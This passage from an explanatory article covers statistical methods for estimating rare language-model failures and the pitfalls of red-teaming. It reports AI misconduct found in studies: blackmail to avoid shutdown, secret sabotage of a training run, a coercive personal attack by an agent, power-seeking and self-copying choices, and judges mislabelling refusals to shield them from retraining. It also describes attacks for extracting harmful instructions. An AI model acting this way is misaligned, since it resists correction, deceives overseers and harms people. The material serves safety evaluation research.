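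Parulekar and Liu apply this to the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Activations can change by small amounts, which makes it easier to move gradually towards a failure. The method also doesn't need D(x). It keeps the changes plausible by using a distribution fitted to the activations from ordinary inputs. The estimate is therefore unbiased only for that fitted distribution, which could be inaccurate in the tails, where accuracy matters most.

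When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, extrapolation by recombining activations could win because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. Since a method can do well on this test by overestimating, developers need to know whether it tends to estimate too high or too low, as well as how it ranks.

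All of these results concern random strings and a single output token. Users don't choose each word independently, and most failures that worry developers depend on a whole response.

### Making the model worse on purpose

Four papers from 2026 estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare response. Two of them build a second model that fails more often than the target, sample from it, and reweight the results.

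*Estimating Tail Risks* does this by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations as it generates a response. The numbers come from the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe examples. Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the responses less like the target's own, so the weights become more uneven. To reduce this unevenness, the team mixes the steered model's token probabilities with the target's and uses the target alone after the first few tokens, so the rest of the response doesn't affect the weight. The team sets the steering strength, the mix and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the prompts.

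The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to get estimates that roughly matched those from 10,000 plain samples. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on two of the models, using leading questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. The same steered model can be used for all the prompts in a set, which would be useful for averaging over many logged prompts.

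The comparison left out any prompt for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no failures, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* still estimates a failure rate of 5 in a trillion for one prompt, which nobody could check by plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues instead train the second model, using a method they call iterative unalignment. They start with a copy of the target and train it to increase a training signal related to the failure, minus λ times the copy's KL divergence from the original. Perez and colleagues trained their attacker with a similar objective, but had no importance weights for converting its successes into a failure rate. Yang and colleagues also adjust λ during training, increasing the penalty whenever the effective sample size falls below a set level. After training, the testers draw fresh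 responses from the copy and weight them to estimate the target's failure rate.

The training signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could reward delete commands. Many of the resulting samples would be harmless, which wastes compute but doesn't bias the estimate. A signal that doesn't cover one way of failing is a more serious problem, because the KL penalty can't restore failures that the training doesn't target.

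The team tested this on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. In the main tests, a "failure" means that a chosen token appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The team could easily calculate the true rate of such an event by adding up the probabilities that the model gives the token at each step until it appears, so they could check estimates down to about one in a billion.

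For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95 per cent of the time. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. With training included, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

The reduction in compute was much smaller for more complicated events. When three chosen tokens had to appear in any order, the method used at best 11 times less compute, for an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. For an event that occurred 0.66 per cent of the time, training made the method use about 150 times more compute than plain sampling. The tests also had an unusually good training signal, the probability of the chosen token. Testers looking for responses that encourage a delusion would not have such a direct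 signal.

### Copying promising responses from the original model

The other two papers adapt methods from physics and chemistry, and use only text written by the target model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling. The program cuts a finished response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours responses with more extreme scores. Repeating this with different strengths of bias towards extreme scores produces overlapping sets of responses, from ordinary to very unusual. The program uses the overlaps to work out how common each score would be without the bias.

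Researchers tested path sampling by estimating how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. Path sampling and plain sampling each generated about 400 million tokens. Path sampling gave estimates for reading-difficulty scores that were orders of magnitude rarer than any the plain samples could measure. But for the rarest scores, halving the length of the runs could change an estimate by almost its full size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

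Many of the least readable of the rare responses repeated a syllable dozens of times. The model gave this repetition a high probability even though the training data contained nothing like it.

Yang and colleagues tested path sampling on their own token events, giving it about 38 per cent more compute than their method. Path sampling worked for moderately rare events but found none with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They think it has trouble moving between very different responses when it can only change one ending at a time.

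*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to unfinished responses. Suppose the target model starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, the program groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. If a promising group has only five responses, the program might replace them with 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.00005, and drop some responses from crowded groups to make room. It keeps the total weight of each group the same. The model then continues all the responses, and the program sorts them again. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that end in a failure.

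The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program chooses the groups, because every token comes from the target model and the copying preserves the total weight. Poorly chosen groups only make it noisier. The judge's score is a poor guide when a response has barely begun, so Liu and colleagues first group responses by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

In the main example, TinyStories-33M continues a story about a mysterious cabinet, and the failure is a toxic continuation. About a million plain samples contained 13 failures, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by the judge's score alone was less than half as efficient. With 14,336 samples, even the best version had a typical error larger than the failure rate itself.

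Liu and colleagues also ran two methods that use proposals, including the steering method from *Estimating Tail Risks*. They don't report efficiency for either, but by the same calculation, both were less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt. This is weak evidence against the methods, because each result comes from only 40 runs and a few extreme estimates can account for most of the measured error.

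Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when testers change what counts as a failure. In another test, the team reused the old samples but lowered the toxicity cut-off, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The two methods with proposals underestimated the rate by about 60 per cent, because their proposals had concentrated on the original, more toxic responses. The better weighted ensembles were within about 2 per cent of the reference.

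| Method | Target models | Rates checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) | Five open chat models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | TinyStories-8M | No independent check in the far tail | No single figure |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 | Down to about 1 in a billion | About 950 times less compute for single tokens in 50-token outputs |
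| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | TinyStories-33M, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | About 1 in 80,000 in the main example | 2.2 times fewer samples |

These reductions in sampling aren't directly comparable. Plain sampling needs more samples as failures get rarer, while the number needed with a good proposal may hardly change, so a method tested on rarer events will tend to show a larger reduction. The papers also measure different kinds of events, and they verify rates near one in a billion only for the appearance of particular tokens, not for harmful responses.

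### Why most red-teaming finds have no weight

To use importance sampling on real traffic, testers need to know D(x) for each input they draw. Logs contain samples from D but not their probabilities. A language model that simulates users provides both, because it can calculate the probability of any message. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution, and *Estimating Tail Risks* lists a model of ordinary users as valuable future work.

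The simulator's errors would then directly affect the weights. As with the KL limit, small errors in each token's probability add up over a long prompt.

Long inputs also make the weights more uneven, even with a perfect simulator. The weight of a prompt is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and is independent of the others. For prompts of 100 tokens, the effective sample size is then about 1.8 per cent of the number of failures. For 200 tokens, it is about 0.03 per cent, so 1,000 failures would give an effective sample size below one. The longest outputs in the tests of iterative unalignment had 50 tokens, while a coding agent's session can have many thousands.

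Testers also need Q(x), the probability that their search would produce the prompt it found. Nobody can calculate this for a human tester. It is nearly as hard for most prompt-optimisation algorithms, because they try many candidates and build on the best, so the probability of the final prompt is a sum over every path the search could have taken to reach it. Picking the best of 25 prompts, as Li and colleagues do with their investigator, or rolling back a conversation in Petri, causes the same difficulty. Without Q(x), testers can't weight the prompts they find, so those prompts can't contribute to an estimate of r.

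A trained attacker that writes each prompt in one go is an exception. The attacker trained by Perez and colleagues assigns a probability to every prompt it writes, so testers could stop training it, draw fresh prompts and weight all the failures among them. This is harder if the attacker reasons privately before writing, because many lines of reasoning could have led to the same prompt.

Prompts found by other searches can still help testers build a proposal. Lee, Kim and colleagues already retrain an attacker on prompts collected by an earlier search, and testers could weight new prompts from such a model even if they couldn't weight the originals. The retrained attacker would probably miss the same kinds of failure that the earlier search missed, so the estimate would be more useful as a lower limit on r than as a measurement of it.

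Weighted ensembles and path sampling don't require calculating any probabilities. They only need a model that can continue a partial text, so in principle testers could apply them to a simulator's messages as well as to the target's responses. A program could start 1,000 simulated messages, copy the promising ones halfway through, and divide each one's weight among its copies. This resembles Roger's idea of switching seeds partway through a message, but it would give an estimate of the rate as well as a limit. Logs can't replace the simulator because testers can't have a real user finish the same message in many different ways. The main difficulty would be telling which half-written messages are promising.

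## Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation doesn't require the probability of each query under D, which logs don't supply. Testers draw a random sample of queries from D, estimate the elicitation probability p(x) of each, and use the highest values to predict the highest p(x) among far more queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed this method in February 2025.

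The method gets more information from a sample than counting failures does. If testers send 1,000 queries once each and see no failures, the riskiest query might fail once in a thousand tries or once in a trillion. The elicitation probabilities distinguish these cases, and the spacing of the highest ones suggests how fast the risk will grow with more queries.

### What the method forecasts

Let T(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A sample of 1,000 queries gives a rough idea of T(100) but says nothing directly about T(1,000,000). Once testers have extrapolated T(n), they can forecast three quantities:

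- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n queries. The forecast is T(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 50 per cent. The forecast is 1/n for the n at which T(n) equals the threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when n queries get one response each. A program simulates it by drawing queries at random, using measured probabilities for the common ones and T(n) for those too rare to appear in the sample.

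Aggregate risk depends on the whole distribution of p(x), while the other two describe only the riskiest queries.

### The tail fit

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution as the number of draws grows. The type depends on the tail index, ξ, which describes how quickly large values become rare. Zhou (2026) explains in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that a positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means that the tail falls off exponentially, and a negative ξ means that the values have a hard upper limit. The type with ξ = 0 is the Gumbel distribution.

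Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1 and may differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues first convert each one to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 per cent has −1.53 and 50 per cent has 0.37. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1. The method assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, and then has four steps:

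1. Rank the m scores from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high, as i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back, T(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake. The formula implies that −ln T(n) follows a power law in n. Since a is negative, −ln T(n) shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n.

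The theorem doesn't establish that the tail is of the Gumbel type, or that 1,000 queries are enough to see it. Jones and colleagues support the assumption partly by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls as a power of the compute used. They reason that picking the worst of more and more queries resembles running an optimisation for longer. Their forecasts were often accurate, which is better support.

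### From 1,000 queries to a million

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers measure p(x) for 1,000 random queries, and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line. Four of them are:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,800 | −2.07 | −6.22 |
| 5 | 1 in 13,800 | −2.25 | −5.30 |
| 10 | 1 in 56,800 | −2.39 | −4.61 |

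The line has a = −5 and b = −16.57. For a million queries, ln n is 13.82, so the forecast score is −(13.82 − 16.57)/(−5), or −0.55, which converts to a failure probability of 18 per cent. The same line gives 1.3 per cent for 10,000 queries and 6.4 per cent for 100,000. It forecasts that the worst of a million queries will fail about once in six tries, although no query in the sample failed more than once in 1,000.

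To estimate the deployment rate r, the testers average p(x) along the line. The riskiest hundredth of queries would contribute about 7.5 failures per million uses. Using only the ten measured values would give a lower figure, 1.9, because a sample of 1,000 usually misses the rare queries that contribute most.

The line can also help to interpret a prompt that a red team has found. If the prompt produces a failure half the time, the line implies that about one query in 98 million would be at least that risky. That is an extrapolation by a factor of nearly 100,000, much further than anyone has tested.

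A forecast like this can depend heavily on one query. If the riskiest query in the sample had failed once in 100 tries instead of once in 1,000, with the other nine unchanged, the refitted line would predict a 67 per cent failure rate for the worst of a million queries.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

The fit needs ten elicitation probabilities above zero, which can be hard to get by counting. A query that fails once in 10,000 tries has a 95 per cent chance of producing no failures in 500 responses. If it produces none, its estimated probability is zero, which has no usable score.

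In most of their experiments on harmful instructions, Jones and colleagues avoid this by choosing one harmful sentence in advance, such as one that names a key ingredient. A single run of the target model gives the probability of that exact sentence, however small it is. But the model could reveal the same fact in thousands of other ways, so the forecast describes the risk of a harmful answer only if the chosen sentence becomes more or less probable along with all the others. This might not hold for a query that asks for a poem, since the model could reveal the fact in verse while the chosen sentence stayed very improbable.

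A second approach measures only the probability of the key word, given the query and the part of the sentence before it. This gives much higher probabilities, but it assumes that the response has already begun in a particular way. Users can arrange that only if the service lets them write the start of the model's response.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes replacing the fixed sentence with importance sampling, because importance sampling can cover any response that a judge considers harmful. The paper also tests a forecast. It splits 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random, uses 30 per cent to estimate the distribution of p(x), and predicts the worst cases in the other 70 per cent. The predictions were close, but the test is easy because the second group is only 2.3 times as large as the first and rewordings of the same request appear in both.

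### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of failure. The first was giving instructions related to 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the information. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The team made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on much larger, separate sets of queries from the same source.

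The second kind was choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question. In the 107 questions, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here the team varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The elicitation probability was the probability the model gave to the letter of the misaligned answer, which the team could read directly from the model.

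For comparison, a simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
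| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail fit did better in every row. For harmful instructions, it also underestimated the worst query, which is the more dangerous mistake, less often than the bell curve did (34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent).

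An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Of the forecasts for the worst query, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the average to reach 1.7, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Anthropic's summary gives a higher figure, 86 per cent within a factor of ten, which applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Many of the probabilities were also too small to matter in any deployment, since the paper plots them on a scale that goes down to 10^−40.

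The small errors for the worst system prompt are partly due to easier cases, in which at least one sampled prompt already made the misaligned answer likely. When no sampled prompt made that answer more than 50 per cent likely, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods performed about equally well.

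The most realistic test used actual responses instead of a fixed sentence. The team sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the sample. When the highest probability rose from below 50 per cent in the sample to above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the forecast predicted a rise that didn't happen.

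Much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the sample. Averaging forecasts from many samples halved the error for the share of risky queries. A developer with only one sample of 1,000 queries can't do this, but a larger sample also helps. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the error for the worst query by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

None of the tests went more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. For the longest forecasts of aggregate risk, which covered 500,000 queries, Jones and colleagues drew repeatedly from the same 100,000, so no new rare queries could appear. They think the method could extend to billions of queries because the line would extend only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But each tenfold increase in queries is another chance for a rare kind of query to appear that wasn't in the sample.

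### Dividing a red-teaming budget

Red teams can use the same forecasts to decide which attacker to run. Suppose a budget pays for 50,000 queries from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one. The testers take a small sample from each, extrapolate both lines, and choose the attacker with the higher forecast for its worst query. They don't need to know D, because each forecast is about the queries that the attacker itself writes.

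Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap attacker and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one, in 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price. The forecast identified the better attacker in 63 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the two attackers' worst queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time. In one case, it correctly favoured Haiku even though Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster as more were sampled, because the budget bought ten times as many queries from Haiku.

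### Noise and curvature in the tail

All the queries in these experiments came from language models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real messages that WildChat marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst case among 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

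Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three causes. One is chance, because testers don't know how rare the highest scores in a sample really are. On average, the usual estimate, i/(m + 1), makes these scores look more common than they are. The line then rises too steeply, and the forecast tends to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. For a sample of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 2.7 times as large. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst query about two-thirds of the time. Testers can remove the bias by adjusting the estimates of rarity, but the random error remains.

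The tail may also be curved. If large scores become rare faster than an exponential tail allows, the forecast is too high, and if they become rare more slowly, it is too low. Ten points are far too few to detect this. Zhou gives the standard error of the shape parameter ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k when testers estimate it from the k highest values. For k = 10 and a true ξ of zero, this is about 0.3. In the worked example, if the spread at the tenth-highest score stays the same, changing ξ to −0.3 would reduce the forecast for a million queries from 18 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 would raise it to almost 100 per cent.

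A good fit in the sample doesn't rule out such errors. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, ξ for the toxicity of a model's responses appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97 when Zhou added random noise to the model's inputs, even though all the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The estimates also depended on the scale of the scores. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 seemed to have heavy tails, but after Zhou transformed the scores to remove those limits, ξ was close to zero for most of the four models. This gives the Gumbel assumption some indirect support, though Zhou measured how toxic single responses were rather than how likely each prompt was to cause a failure.

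### Queries missing from the sample

The remaining cause of error is the most serious for rare failures. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always makes the model fail, and that the model's behaviour on other queries gives no sign of this. A random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the testers in the worked example would still forecast that the worst of a million queries fails 18 per cent of the time, when about 100 of those queries would fail every time. Their estimate of r would be about 14 times too low.

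Fitting the line differently can't solve this, because the sample contains no information about the missing kind of query. A red team can help by looking for kinds of query that the sample lacks. If it finds one, testers can measure its share of the logs and add its failures to the forecast. They can't add the red team's prompts to the sample, because the ranks are meaningful only if the queries were drawn at random from D.

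The same problem arises if D differs slightly from the simulator or old log that the testers sample from. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A simulator that matched D except for omitting the failing kind of query in the example would have a divergence from D of only 0.0001 nats, and a realism judge would have almost no chance of noticing the omission.

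Users who adapt cause a larger shift. Jones and colleagues assume that the sample and the deployment come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers don't change their queries in response to the model's answers. A real attacker who gets a partial answer will build on it, and people will copy a prompt that works. The forecast for a million independent queries then no longer applies, because later queries depend on earlier ones. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts with queries from the live service. This would account for a gradual change, but a jailbreak that spreads in a day could cause many failures before the forecast was updated.

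### Making the tail easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small sample and a simulated deployment, forecast the highest scores in the deployment from the sample, and train the model to reduce the error. In one test, a model with 600 million parameters had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, and a rare kind of optimised attack was usually missing from the sample. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

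A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Without a safeguard against this, training raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. The method needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it suits developers who will make many forecasts for similar tasks. It offers little protection against kinds of failure that the training prompts don't include.

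Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by using multilevel splitting on the random numbers behind their prompt generator, sometimes with as few as 200 queries to the target model. Testers who use this method observe the rare failures directly, so they don't need to assume that the tail is straight. But the method requires a generator whose prompts can be changed step by step, so testers can't apply it directly to a fixed set of logged queries.

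## Accounting for the red team's choices and the judge's errors

The methods described so far limit, count or reweight the red team's prompts, but they don't record its other choices, such as which scenario to build, which model to run it on, what system prompt to give the model, what counts as a failure and which result to publish. Testers who make these choices after seeing the model's responses are searching too, and this search can select results as strongly as a search over prompts. The judge that counts the failures also makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

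### Rewriting a scenario until the model fails

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent acting harmfully against its operator's wishes. In one fictional scenario, the model had access to a man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

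*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how the team built such scenarios. If the model decided to email the chief executive, the team added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They closed off options in this way until the harmful action looked like the best one left. Lynch points out that nobody told the model to take that action, and that it could always have accepted its replacement. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he describes "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude.

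The team chose its edits after seeing what the model had just done, so the number of versions can greatly understate the optimisation pressure. Suppose each of six ordinary ways out is missing from one in ten real situations, independently of the others. A team can remove all six with six edits, even though only one real situation in a million would lack them all.

According to Lynch's post, the same prompts then produced blackmail in every other frontier model the team tried. The team had developed the prompts on Claude, so the other models were something like a fresh test. Their failures are good evidence that the behaviour isn't specific to Claude, but they don't show how often such a situation arises.

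### The dispute over agentic misalignment

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of evidence soon afterwards in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing it to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers noted down their animals' most impressive signs, such as "water bird" for a swan, without asking how often an apt combination would come up by chance. These efforts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

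Summerfield and colleagues accept that the blackmail study shows models can behave harmfully. But they argue that it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so, or how often they would in the real world, because nobody knows whether the behaviour would occur in a less contrived scenario. They note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

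Summerfield and colleagues also want control conditions. Many of these studies use a menacing story to give the model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing its own shutdown. Their suggested control presents the same conflict in a harmless story, where the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often there, the shutdown result may only show how models handle conflicting instructions.

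Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher involved in the study, replied that its authors had always stated "front-and-centre" that the behaviour came from stress-testing and didn't represent normal use. He also argued that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results. Another author, Sören Mindermann, told Transformer that the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and that the field needs fast exploration as well as rigorous experiments because models change so quickly. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release is sometimes justified, but think the field now puts too much weight on speed. The Oxford researcher Harry Mayne, in his post *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, calls their core recommendations hard to argue against.

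The two sides hardly disagree about frequency. The study supports the claim that blackmail can occur, and one contrived example is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone. The percentage of runs that end in blackmail describes the finished scenario and has no known relation to r. The two sides still disagree about whether contrived failures are a useful early sign of ordinary ones.

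*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident as a warning sign. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This gives the paper some support, because it shows that an agent has tried to coerce someone outside a test. But one incident, without a count of comparable uses, isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

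### Choosing the model, the setting and the definition

The 2026 follow-up report to the blackmail study is more explicit about how the team selected scenarios. The team wrote new scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts. When a scenario produced a compelling failure, they ran it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run that it had objected to. The other 11 models did so once in 220 runs combined.

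The 95 per cent interval for Gemini's rate is 34 to 74 per cent, which accounts only for chance variation across the 20 runs. The team developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have low rates because nobody looked for a version that works on them. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to rank models.

In another scenario, Opus 4.5 encouraged an employee to reveal confidential safety results and helped her word the message. This was the scenario's main case study, yet Opus 4.5 scored zero out of 20 in the count of leaks, which excluded anything a person sent with the model's help. Opus 4.5 had also leaked more in earlier versions of the scenario with a more active human go-between. Whether the model appeared to have a problem therefore depended on how the team defined a leak and which version of the scenario it used.

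A loose definition can also make a rate too high. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of models cheating at chess that counted unexpected moves as "hacking" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An ordinary bad move would count as cheating under that definition.

Testers can explore freely if they then fix the scenario, model version, system prompt and definition of the failure, and take the final count from new data. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts before looking at the production results. To test how much a result depends on one edited scenario, testers could give a short description of the scenario to people who have never seen the target model's responses and ask each to write their own version. The share of these versions that cause the failure would show whether the failure depends on the original team's edits, but that share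 still wouldn't be r.

Testers should also report the results they didn't highlight. If they compare two models on 20 independent kinds of failure, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one failure rate will appear to have changed even if none has.

### Reporting the best of many runs

As in the search over categories, picking the worst result overstates the failure rate even if all the prompts are equally bad. Suppose a red team has 1,000 prompts, each with an elicitation probability of 1 per cent, and runs each prompt 100 times. A typical prompt will fail once, but some will fail more often by chance, and about 90 per cent of the time the highest count will be 5 or 6 failures. The team would then report a prompt that fails 5 or 6 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

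The usual confidence interval for 5 failures in 100 runs is about 2 to 11 per cent, which excludes the true rate. The formula assumes that the testers chose the prompt before seeing the results.

The remedy is to run the chosen prompt again and use only the new runs. In 1,000 new runs, it would fail about 10 times, giving an estimate of 1 per cent with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. This adds only 1 per cent to the 100,000 runs the team has done. If some prompts really are worse than others, the team can use new runs to measure by how much. But if the team retests its ten best prompts and again reports only the worst result, the estimate will still be biased, though less than before.

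The same thing happens with models. If 12 models each fail 10 per cent of the time and testers run each one 20 times, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will fail in 20 per cent or more of its runs. Fresh runs correct this error too, but they still measure p(x) rather than r.

### False alarms and missed failures

False alarms inflate the count of a rare failure just as they inflate the measured share of a rare category. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. A million responses will contain 10 real failures and produce about 100 false alarms, or ten for each real failure. If the judge also misses a fifth of the real failures, the expected results are:

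| | Real failures | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 999,890 |

The share of flagged responses is 10.8 in 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate.

As with a rare category, people can check everything the judge flags, which here means reading 108 responses and confirming 8. To account for missed failures, they also have to read some of the responses that the judge didn't flag. If the judge flags F of N responses, people confirm a share v of the flagged ones, and they find failures in a share w of a random sample of the rest, the corrected rate is

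r = [F · v + (N − F) · w]/N.

Estimating w by random sampling is as hard as the original problem. The true value here is 2 in a million, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would almost certainly contain no failures. By the 3/n rule, finding none would only show that w is below about 3 in 1,000, so there could still be up to 3,000 missed failures.

If the judge gives scores, people can focus on the responses just below the cut-off. For example, they could read a random fifth of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged responses and count each failure they find as five. This will miss failures that the judge scores as completely harmless. Testers can also run the judge on failures that people found without it. If it catches 80 of 100, dividing the 8 confirmed failures by 0.8 gives the correct total of 10. This assumes that the missed failures are no harder to spot than the ones people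 already know about.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 2 of the 100 false alarms, the count rises from 8 to 10, so a second person should read every confirmed case. Reviewers should also see flagged and unflagged responses mixed together, without knowing which are which. Some cases will stay unclear, such as a security flaw in a model's code that could be sabotage or an honest mistake. Testers can calculate the rate with and without these cases.

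All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at a steady rate, but a small change to its prompt can greatly alter that rate. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the model had complied. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview labelled 85.6 per cent of the refusals compliant. When the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" examples instead, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

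Judges from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the team had chosen subjects on which Claude models often object, so those judges may be unreliable on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the model then gave no usable label 75.6 per cent of the time, mostly because it declined to choose. Testers who exclude such cases from the count may be removing the most difficult ones.

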